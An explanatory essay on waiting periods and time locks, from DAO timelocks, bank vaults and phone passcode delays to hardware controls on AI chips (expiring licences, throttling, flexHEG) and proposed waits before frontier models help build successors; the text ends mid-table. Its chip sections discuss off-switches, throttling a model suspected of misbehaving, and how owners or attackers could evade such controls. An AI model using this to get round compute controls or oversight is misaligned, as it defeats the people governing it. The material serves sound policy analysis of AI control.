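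Some waiting periods fail because nobody is watching for proposals. In October 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to take over the assets of Synthetify, a small exchange. Voting stayed open for seven days, but according to *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024), none of the members took part, so nobody vetoed it. A longer wait would hardly have helped, because the members had stopped paying attention.

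Even a two-day wait can be long enough to stop a transfer when people are paying attention. In July 2024 a group of Compound's token holders narrowly won a vote to put about $24 million of the project's tokens into a product of their own. Opponents called the plan an attack. During the two-day wait, the two sides negotiated a compromise and the proposer cancelled the transfer.

Software can do some of the watching. *Mind the Gap* proposes simulating each proposal from the vote through to execution and comparing the result with the proposal's description while there is still time to object. This would catch a proposal whose code doesn't match its description, but people would still have to judge whether an openly described change is a good idea.

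### The facility's rules on a ledger

The shared computing facility could use a timelock contract for its 30-day wait. The contract would store the hash of the current rule file, and the loading program would accept only a file that matched that hash. To change the rules, the operator would queue a new hash, publish the file, and wait. The operator could no longer backdate the notice or set the clock forward, and a committee of users could have the power to cancel the change.

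But the contract controls only its own record of which file is current. A token exists only on the ledger, so nobody can move it except by the ledger's rules, whereas the loading program and the users' data are still on the operator's machines. An administrator could bypass the program as easily as before, or give it a false copy of the ledger, and the contract would still show the old rules as in force.

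## Clocks and hardware that hold the lock

A ledger can't protect the shared computing facility's own machines, so the lock has to be attached to them. Banks had locks of this kind by the 1870s, with a clock that blocked the vault's bolts.

### The time lock on a bank vault

A time lock keeps a vault shut until a clock runs down, even if someone enters the right combination. An employee winds the clock for the number of hours the vault should stay shut, then closes the door. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* gives Friday evening to Monday morning as a typical setting.

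The clock in a vault's time lock is mounted on the inside of the door, so anyone who wants to move it forward has to get through the door first. Hackaday's *Gaze Upon This Intricate Victorian Era Time Lock* (2019) describes a Yale model that was sealed against tampering. The small holes for its winding key are in the front, which faces the inside of the vault when the door is closed.

Historians and sellers disagree about which time lock was installed first. *A brief history of the time lock industry* credits a lock at a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, which worked for eight years without incident, although its maker produced fewer than a dozen. Safeguard Safes' *The origins of the S&G time lock* credits James Sargent, who built one from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He fitted it to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois, in May 1874, and the bank used it for nearly forty years.

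If a vault's only clock stopped on Saturday, the bank couldn't open the vault on Monday. Time locks therefore carry several clock movements, connected so that any one of them can release the bolts when it runs down. If each movement has a 1% chance of stopping over a weekend, three independent ones will all stop about once in a million weekends. In secret-sharing terms, this is a one-of-three scheme, so a single movement that runs fast will open the door early.

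Some large vaults had a fourth movement. According to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, its main benefit was that a bank could keep using the lock with the usual three movements if one broke, but it also impressed customers.

If all the clock movements stop, the door stays shut and the bank has to have it drilled open. Extra movements don't help if a part they share fails. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester New York* warns that a badly made replacement for a shared part, such as the lever through which every movement acts on the bolt, could cause a total failure. A bank would probably have needed a firm approved by its insurer to alter the lock.

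### Waiting after a wrong passcode

Someone who steals a phone can try one passcode after another. On an iPhone, each guess goes through the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that combines the passcode with a secret number built into the chip. Apple designed this calculation to take about 80 milliseconds. A thief could still try all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours, so the Secure Enclave also imposes waits after repeated mistakes, rising from a minute to an hour or more. If the phone restarts during a wait, the wait starts over.

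The count of wrong guesses needs protection too. If the phone kept it in ordinary memory, a thief could copy the memory, make a few guesses, restore the copy and start again from zero. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge did this with an iPhone 5c, a model without a Secure Enclave. Newer iPhones keep the count in a protected storage chip that adds one before it checks a guess, so a thief can't get an uncounted guess by cutting the power.

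Apple writes the software that enforces some of these limits, so it may be able to remove them. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts how the FBI sought court orders in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write and sign a version of its software that would not erase a phone after too many wrong guesses. Apple fought the orders, and the dispute ended when the FBI got into the phones with a third party's help. Apple's engineers and an outside company could therefore both bypass the wait.

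Passcode waits don't help if the thief has watched the owner type the code. In January 2024 Apple introduced a one-hour security delay for this situation. When the phone is away from familiar places such as the owner's home, changing the Apple account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. The owner can use that hour to mark the phone as lost from another device. The wait can end early if the phone detects that it is in a familiar place. This is convenient for owners, but it makes the lock depend partly on the phone's estimate of its location.

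### Savage's waiting period for the police

The same limits that stop thieves also stop police officers with a warrant. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, proposed a compromise in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone would store a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that ordinary software could write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, the police would have to hold the phone for an extended period and get the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular phone. The phone would then display a message at startup to tell the owner about the access.

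The abstract of Savage's paper refers to "extended-duration physical seizure" without specifying a duration. *Seldom* (2024), which proposes an anonymity network with a similar exception for the police, sets the required period of possession at hours to days.

The wait makes secret searches difficult, because an officer who took a phone during a meeting couldn't open it and return it before the owner noticed it was gone. It does less to limit how many phones the police can open, since a thousand seized phones can wait at the same time. The need to seize each phone limits that number.

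Much of the criticism concerned the manufacturer's keys, which an employee could misuse or an outsider could steal. An earlier proposal by the software developer Ray Ozzie, which had no waiting period, has the same weakness. Savage replied that someone with stolen keys would still need to hold each phone for the full period, and that manufacturers already guard the similarly valuable keys they use to sign software updates.

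The cryptographer Matthew Green objected that manufacturers use their update keys perhaps once a month, while police requests would arrive all day and more employees would need access. Ars Technica's *Ray Ozzie’s crypto proposal* (2018), an op-ed about Ozzie's scheme, makes the same point and adds that someone would have to authenticate requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the US alone. According to Monteiro, Savage responded that each use of the keys should require several employees and be recorded so that others could audit it. The researcher Mayank Varia suggested handling requests in batches, as often as manufacturers release updates. If manufacturers release updates monthly, batching could lengthen the wait by as much as a month, which would hardly matter for a trial but could for a kidnapping.

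Eran Tromer, another cryptographer, found a different problem in Ozzie's scheme. In his attack, a criminal steals a victim's phone and lets the police seize a fake one that displays the victim's identification code. The police obtain the unlocking code and enter it into the fake phone, which sends it to the criminal. A waiting period alone wouldn't prevent this, because the criminal can hold the stolen phone for as long as the police hold the fake. Savage outlined some defences but didn't work them into a full protocol.

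Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, object that Savage still relies on a private company to keep the government in check, although less than Ozzie does. In their alternative, each phone secretly selects other phones at random, for example 18. Courts, universities and other custodians can reveal which ones, and the police then have to find at least 12 of them and get a signature from each. The delay comes from finding the phones and collecting the signatures, so a bigger storeroom doesn't shorten it. A dozen members of the public also learn of every search. With these numbers, an attacker who controlled 35% of all phones would have less than a 1% chance of unlocking a given one. The scheme still fails if the police can coerce the custodians and silence the phones' owners.

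### A clock that the owner can't set forward

Savage's component has to measure the days of possession somehow, and the people it restrains are holding it. They could simply change the time on an ordinary computer, as players of mobile games do to skip a wait. A device can use three kinds of clock to prevent this, and a loss of power affects each of them differently:

| Source of time | After a loss of power | How the owner might shorten the wait |
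|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Keeps going until the battery fails, then loses the date | Reset the date or speed up the clock's crystal |
| Signed network time | Needs a new signed message | Get the time server to sign a false time |
| Counter | Keeps its value but misses the time spent switched off | Add to the count, if the chip allows it |

A battery-backed clock counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A typical crystal is accurate to about 20 parts per million, or 52 seconds in 30 days, which is good enough for almost any waiting period. When the battery fails, many clocks return to a fixed date in the past, so a lock set to open in 2030 might stay shut for decades. If the designer lets the owner correct the date after a power failure, the owner can bypass the wait by removing the battery and entering a later date.

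With signed network time, a server sends the current time with a digital signature, and the device checks the signature against a public key it already holds. The signature is essential because most computers set their clocks by unsigned messages, which anyone in control of the network can forge. The owner can still block a signed message or substitute an old one, but either makes the device's clock late, which lengthens the wait. A late clock would also extend a permission that is meant to expire, so in that case the device has to reject old messages. The server could also send a false time, so a cautious designer would require several servers to agree or use the drand signatures described earlier.

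Counters are the most robust of the three, but also the crudest. They can only go up. Some add one for every event, and others add one for every fraction of a second that the device has power. A 30-day wait measured in powered time takes 60 days if the machine is off half the time, so the owner can lengthen the wait by switching the machine off but can't shorten it that way. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with a counter that measures powered time. Its standard prevents anyone from setting the counter back, but lets an authorised user set it forward. That is safe for a permission that should expire, but it would let the user end a waiting period early.

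A good clock must also be inside hardware that its owner can't alter. Suppose the shared computing facility encrypts its users' data and a protected processor gives the key only to the approved loading program. The processor could also send the users an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. An operator who swapped the loading program would lose access to the data, and the users would find out. But research published in 2025 and 2026 found that owners with physical access to protected server processors could extract the processors' secrets and forge their attestations with inexpensive equipment.

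### Physical time-lock puzzles

Time-lock puzzles don't rely on clocks, but a faster machine solves them sooner, as happened with LCS35. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a puzzle that only one particular circuit can help to solve. The circuit is a physical unclonable function (PUF). Tiny manufacturing differences make each copy produce different outputs from the same inputs, and in theory nobody can build a second copy that matches the first.

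The setter uses the circuit to make the puzzle and then hands it over to the solver. Making the puzzle takes four steps:

1. Pick a secret random number k below some limit, such as 1,000, with smaller numbers slightly more likely.
2. Hash k together with the number of the round, which gives a question for the circuit.
3. Ask the circuit that question once, and publish the answer but not k.
4. Repeat this for n rounds, hash all the secret numbers together to get a key, and encrypt the message with it.

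The solver tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, querying the circuit with each candidate until the output matches the published one. With a limit of 1,000, this takes an average of about 418 queries per round, whereas the setter needed only one. The circuit processes one query at a time, so extra computers don't help.

This is the short-key search that Rivest and colleagues rejected in 1996, but with its two faults removed. Luck has little effect because it averages out over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and the solver can't split the search because there is only one circuit.

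Real circuits are noisy, so repeating a question changes about 2% of the bits in the answer. The solver therefore accepts an answer if at most 12 of its 64 bits differ from the published ones. The solver sometimes accepts a wrong number or misses the right one, so the setter also publishes error-correcting data that can repair a limited number of failed rounds.

Sayadi and colleagues built a prototype on an FPGA and measured how long it took to set and solve puzzles of different sizes:

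| Rounds | Puzzles solved | Average time to set | Average time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 3.3 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22 seconds | 8.6 hours |
| 3,000 | 10 | 50 seconds | 26.4 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 | 126 seconds | 7 days 3.6 hours |

The times vary little. Among the 200-round puzzles, the standard deviation of the number of questions was about 4.5% of the average. The week-long puzzle took 38.5 million questions, 1.5% more than predicted. At the same ratio of setup time to lock time, a setter could spend about nine minutes creating a puzzle that locks a message for 30 days.

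The error-correcting data gives a cheat a small advantage, since it can also fill in rounds that the solver has skipped. The week-long run had 36 rounds with no accepted answer and 37 with a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer takes twice as much data as filling in a missing one, so repairing all 73 rounds takes enough data to skip 110 rounds, or about 2% of the wait. Even 2⁶⁰ guesses on ordinary computers would save only about four more rounds.

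The serious weakness is that machine learning could remove the delay. If someone can train a model that predicts the circuit's answers, they can copy it to a thousand computers and no longer have to wait for the circuit. Nobody knows how to build a circuit that reliably resists this. The prototype doesn't try to, and Sayadi and colleagues describe it as a test of timing and error correction. Mathematically, it is a slow version of a well-known design, the 5-XOR arbiter PUF, and four of the five researchers had published an attack on XOR arbiter PUFs in 2025. The solver also collects training data by working on the puzzle. At the prototype's speed of 62 questions per second, collecting a million examples takes four and a half hours.

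The delay also depends on how long the circuit counts oscillations for each comparison, which is set to 10,000 clock cycles. Someone who could lower that number would get faster answers. Sayadi and colleagues assume a tamper-proof case, so their puzzle needs the kind of protection from a hostile owner that server processors have failed to provide.

One proposed use of the device is inheritance, with heirs receiving the circuit and an encrypted message. The heirs would have to keep the device running for the whole wait and would lose the message if they broke it. Circuits also get noisier over a decade, perhaps by more than the error-correcting data can repair.

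### Delays set by the speed of light

The US stock exchange IEX delays orders by sending them through 38 miles (61 kilometres) of coiled optical fibre. Light takes about 300 microseconds to pass through the coil, and the rest of the route brings the total to 350. Without the delay, a fast trader who saw a price change at another exchange might trade at IEX's old price before IEX updated it. Price data from other exchanges doesn't pass through the coil, so IEX can update first. No trader can buy hardware that makes the light go faster, though IEX could let an order bypass the coil.

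A signal takes a fixed minimum time to cross a known distance, and better hardware can't shorten that time as it can a computation. A 30-day delay would need about 530 billion kilometres of fibre. Sending a message back and forth is more practical, provided that each trip can't begin until the previous one ends. *CaSCaDE* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with satellites.

In a design by the satellite company Cryptosat, a ground station signs a message and sends it to a satellite, which signs the result and sends it back, and the two keep taking turns. The chain of signatures shows that the signal made all those trips. With a satellite 500 kilometres overhead, each round trip takes at least 3.3 milliseconds, so a 30-day wait would need about 780 million of them. With a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, it would need about 11 million.

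Baum and colleagues use such chains to build time-lock puzzles, VDFs, and the first delay encryption that doesn't depend on isogenies. Sayadi and colleagues object that the infrastructure is too complex for small or standalone uses.

*How do we secure critical technologies from tampering* (Jensen, 2022) gives a second reason for putting the hardware in space, which is to keep it away from people who might tamper with it. Once a satellite is in orbit, its owner can't attach a probe to the processor. But the distance matters only if the signing keys are at opposite ends of it. Anyone with copies of both keys could produce the whole chain in one room, without sending a signal anywhere. The schemes that Baum and colleagues detailed in a later paper therefore still require trust in some of the parties. For example, users would have to believe that the satellite's key never existed on the ground.

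## Delays and expiring permissions on AI chips

A few companies make nearly all the processors that train and run advanced AI models, and researchers have proposed building time limits into those chips. A chip could stop working unless someone renews its permission, slow down on command, or wait for a set time before applying new rules. The first two ideas have fairly detailed designs, but the best-developed plan for updating a chip's rules doesn't include a wait.

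### Offline licensing

The usual name for an expiring permission is offline licensing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it could work:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent device number and stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can change.
2. The provider writes a licence that names the device, carries a serial number and states how much work the chip may do, then signs it.
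3. The chip checks the signature and the device number, and rejects any licence whose serial number isn't higher than the last one it used.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work.
5. Before the allowance runs out, the operator gets a new licence and loads it.
6. Without a new licence, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

The signature stops operators from forging licences, and the device number stops them from reusing one licence on other chips. An operator could bring a licence to the chips on a memory stick, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

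Intel's On Demand service already does something similar for commercial reasons, requiring customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of their processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design from the research institute RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. A month's computation would take more than eight years.

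The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved, energy or hours. James Petrie, who designed one version of the scheme, prefers to count clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up their allowance. An operator might do this if it expected to lose its licence. Metering by calendar time prevents this, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner can't set back.

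### A time-lock in reverse

If no one acts, a time-lock eventually allows an action it had blocked, while a licensed chip eventually stops working.

An owner cannot easily evade an expiring licence by cutting the chip off from the outside world. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call such a licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking a new licence only makes the chip stop sooner.

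The shut-off isn't immediate, though. If a provider stops renewing 90-day licences, some chips stop the next day and others run for almost three more months. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but they would also give operators more work and make accidental shut-offs more likely. With one-day licences, a two-day failure at the provider would stop every chip.

Licensing can also impose a pause, but only on the operator. If a provider withholds a licence for 30 days, the operator has to wait, but only policy stops the provider from issuing the licence on day three.

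### Slowing a chip down

Much of an AI chip's work is moving data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University studied small circuits that would restrict this movement. They tested the circuits on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, running the main calculations of a language model. A language model processes the prompt, then generates its answer piece by piece, and the two phases use the chip differently.

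The table gives the loss of speed when a circuit cuts a resource to one-eighth or, in the second row, makes a delay eight times longer. L2 is fast memory that the whole chip shares.

| What the circuit restricts | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer | One-bit storage cells added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of L2 | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Time to reach L2 | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Rate at which L2 sends data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
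| Access to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% | None |

No single restriction slows both phases severely, so a chip would need at least two. The added circuits are tiny for a chip with billions of transistors. Of six programs unrelated to language models, only one slowed down much, and only when the circuit restricted local memory. Disabling some of the chip's cores instead slowed nearly everything.

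The circuits can switch to a new level in a single clock cycle. When Ma and Forzani cut resources while the model was reading a prompt, its speed settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, depending on the restriction. At the A100's clock rate, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. (The paper says 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

Throttling that cuts speed by 80% turns a 30-day job into a 150-day job. But an operator with five times as many chips could still finish in 30 days if the job divides well, just as extra machines shorten the search for a short key. A slowed model also starts producing answers almost at once. Throttling therefore makes AI work more expensive without imposing a minimum wait. Ma and Forzani intend it for cases where someone suspects a model is misbehaving and wants time to investigate before deciding whether to switch it off. They measured its effect only on running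 models, not on training them.

They leave open how anyone would detect the misbehaviour. The trigger could be a detector on the chip or a signed command from an outside authority, but an owner could block that command like any other order to stop. A chip that slowed down by default when its licence expired would avoid this problem.

### How the rules on a chip would change

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could inspect everything that goes in or out. This "guarantee processor" could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model.

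Rules about AI go out of date quickly, so somebody must be able to change them. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the guarantee processor stores the public keys of *n* authorised signers. It hashes the new software and accepts the update if at least *k* different signers have validly signed it. A small adjustment could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update could also change who the signers are and how many must agree.

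*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for treaties. The signers would be major states or groups of states, and all of them would have to approve each new set of rules. Each set would expire after, say, three months, so operators would have to install the next one or be unable to use their chips. If the signers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

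The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one is enough, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If the number is high, a few states can threaten to let the permissions on everyone's chips expire. With three signers and a majority rule, any two can make this threat against the third.

Neither of these procedures specifies a waiting period between approval and effect. An operator can put off installing an update until its current licence or rules expire, which may be three months away, so it has time to adapt to stricter rules. But it can also install the update the same day. If the signers raise the limit on training runs, an operator can start a larger run that day, and outsiders are not guaranteed any notice.

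Adding a wait looks feasible because the guarantee processor already has to keep time and check signatures. Like the loading program at the shared computing facility, the processor could accept an update only if the update's hash had been in a public log for 30 days. As in a timelock contract, any change to the delay would have to wait too. The signers would have to decide whether urgent security repairs should also wait.

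### Two waits the design does include

An owner could bind its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, during which even the owner couldn't withdraw. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties to an agreement make matching commitments and renew them well before they expire. If everyone is due to renew a one-year commitment three months early, a party that doesn't renew gives the others three months' warning that it intends to leave.

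Petrie and Aarne also describe a waiting period for data from outside the system. If the rules stopped any training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a developer could save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and load it into a supposedly new run. To slow this down, the guarantee processor could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it or its hash had appeared on a public blockchain at least three months earlier. Nobody can publish a checkpoint's hash before the checkpoint exists, so every restart would add a three-month wait. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take at least 30 months.

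### How close the mechanisms are to working

Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware by how ready they are. These are the ratings most relevant to time limits:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to report or license large training runs | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Counting a chip's operations securely | Needs research and development |
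| Verifying claims about a chip's use with flexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Remote shut-off or slowdown | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Most tools governments could use today depend on paperwork, inspections, export controls or the cooperation of cloud companies. The ratings are one engineer's judgments based on published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be further along.

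How secure a chip must be depends on who attacks it. A company trying to avoid the rules would probably look for errors in the licence check or replace the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Existing methods, such as accepting only signed firmware, can in principle defend against this. A well-funded criminal group could measure the chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. A state could rewire individual chips in a laboratory, but probably not thousands of them. Ansari is more concerned that a state might plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would then be in every chip.

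Petrie's off-switch design spreads thousands of small licence checkers across a chip, each able to disable an essential circuit. Ten thousand of them, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. Ansari doubts that such small checkers have room for defences against power measurement and voltage attacks. FlexHEG's single case is easier to protect, but an attacker has only one barrier to break. Ansari thinks neither design has to be unbreakable, as long as attacks cost more than compliance or leave traces that inspectors can find.

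### Chips already sold

Existing chips have none of this special hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, or longer if the world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly than it has been.

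FlexHEG was meant to be ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet manufactured either flexHEG or Petrie's off-switches. A version built into the chip will therefore almost certainly not be ready by 2027.

Other options are faster but weaker. A manufacturer could add a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update, but owners who didn't want the check would have little reason to install it. Engineers could also replace a part such as the network card, but an attacker could disconnect that more easily than a circuit inside the chip. Meanwhile, old chips are becoming easier to combine. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by the ordinary internet.

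### The dispute over remote shut-off

Supporters of these controls point out that chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and software. A smuggled chip would be of little use once its licence ran out. Petrie and colleagues add that built-in rules also work on terrorists who don't fear punishment and on states powerful enough to resist it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers could benefit too, because governments might allow sales to more countries if they could monitor exported chips.

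Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025, saying that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any because hackers could exploit them. The objection is strongest against chips that obey a stop command, because anyone who stole the command key could shut down data centres immediately. Expiring licences have no such command, but an attacker who disabled the licence provider could still stop every chip within one licence term, and an attacker who stole the provider's signing key could keep smuggled chips running.

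The industry has also opposed a requirement merely to track chips. According to a November 2026 Newsroom America summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, the congressman behind the requirement, that tracking was technically feasible. If so, the dispute is more about whether chip makers should have to track chips than about whether they can.

The civil-liberties objection is about who would issue the licences. A government could refuse them to its critics or to a university laboratory, and large AI companies could lobby for conditions that keep competitors out. Countries that import chips would depend on the few that make them, above all the United States. Ansari quotes such warnings from Heim, Anderljung and Belfield and from Sastry and colleagues, all of whom broadly favour governing AI through computing power.

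Petrie and colleagues would protect users by letting a licence from any one of several governments keep a chip running, so all of those governments would have to agree before anyone lost access. The treaty report would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude personal devices. A chip could also permanently keep a minimum set of permissions, such as small-scale computing or running approved models, even after losing its licence. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that the signers couldn't repair a security flaw in those permissions without the users' cooperation. A generous minimum would also weaken the controls.

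*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse form of abuse. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign further updates. If the rules then expired, every other country's chips would stop while that state's chips kept working. Letting a majority extend the old rules removes this threat, as long as the state has no allies among the signers.

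### The Chip Security Act

On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming US law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators had included it in the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text came out on 8 December. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, and the three measures together would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Both chambers of Congress still had to vote, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they were on track to pass the measures within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee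 had endorsed the chip bills the week before.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for certain exported chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware or software that reports a chip's location, or periodic visits by auditors. Rehman objects that owners could hide smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. The quoted requirement covers detecting diverted chips and doesn't require a chip to stop when a licence expires, slow down on command, or wait before applying new rules.

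## Waiting periods for new AI models

The best-known waiting period in AI, which uses no special hardware, would apply to models that help build their successors. AI companies already use their newest models this way, in a process called recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that much more capable models should have to wait before helping to build new ones.

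### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argues that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time for safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a US law, including a speed limit on self-improvement.

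*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposed speed limit that works as a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. (Frontier models are the most capable of their time.) A qualified agency could then make the wait much longer.

Amodei presents the wait as a way to separate acceptable uses of AI in AI development from unacceptable ones. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to speed up arithmetic on their chips, and Amodei sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

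Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for work "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow.

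Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This delays the creation of a model, whereas the 14-day wait delays one use of a finished model. OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

Both of Amodei's waiting periods apply inside the company, where a model can do harm before any customer sees it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists the risks of misuse by insiders, misbehaviour by the model, and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing a public release without also postponing internal use. The developer's researchers would then keep working with a model that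 outsiders couldn't examine.

### Why both are policy rules

Anthropic's waiting period applies only to research meant to make later models more capable. It starts when training ends and lasts 14 days by the company's own calendar, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model by then. Anthropic's management could shorten it by declaring the experiment finished, and an employee with access to the model could break it by starting a research job on day three. One person could therefore end the wait early, as with the governance mode of Amazon's file lock.

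A law would penalize breaking the waiting period, but anyone with access to the model could still run it. Amodei wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, to check that companies keep their commitments, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators may notice that a team has used a model too early, but they can't undo what the team has already learned from it.

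### Wang's filing rule

On 11 November, before Amodei's second essay, Anna Wang (2026) proposed a stricter wait in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It applies to each checkpoint separately:

1. The developer takes a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash.
2. For X days after the filing, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though it may go on training it.
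3. After X days, the developer may use the checkpoint internally for other work.

A legislature would initially set the waiting period, X, at 10 days and might raise it to as many as 90. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks, in models with memory, or among many models working together.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This comparison prevents a developer from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means 10% better on some test, and a developer starts from the last model that waited and makes a series of versions, each 2% better than the one before. The fifth version would be 10.4% better than the model that waited, so the rule would apply. If each version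 were compared only with its predecessor, none would ever have to wait.

Wang also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it. A block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also accumulate better training methods during the wait, which they could then apply all at once.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, only for responding to a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer that has just trained a patched model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

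The filing shows that the checkpoint existed by a certain date, according to the auditor's clock instead of the developer's. This provides better evidence for applying Wang's rule, but it is still a policy rule because the hash doesn't stop anyone from running the file.

A California bill, SB 27, takes a similar approach. State senator Josh Becker introduced it in early December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the largest developers could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. They could not use it to automate their own frontier research. The bill would apply from April 2027 to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and have trained at least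 one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### How much time a wait would buy

Forecasters call these waits deployment lags. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) defines a lag as a requirement that companies do their AI research with models at least a set number of months old, or with models no more capable than those they had that many months ago. A "freeze" instead sets a fixed level of capability that research models may not exceed. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included a deployment lag among its options and suggested that the models be at least nine months old.

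Lifland, a member of the same group, gives its forecasts for Amodei's shorter waits. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest forecasting model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* the effect of letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make models more capable.

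| Measure | What it postpones | Expected delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
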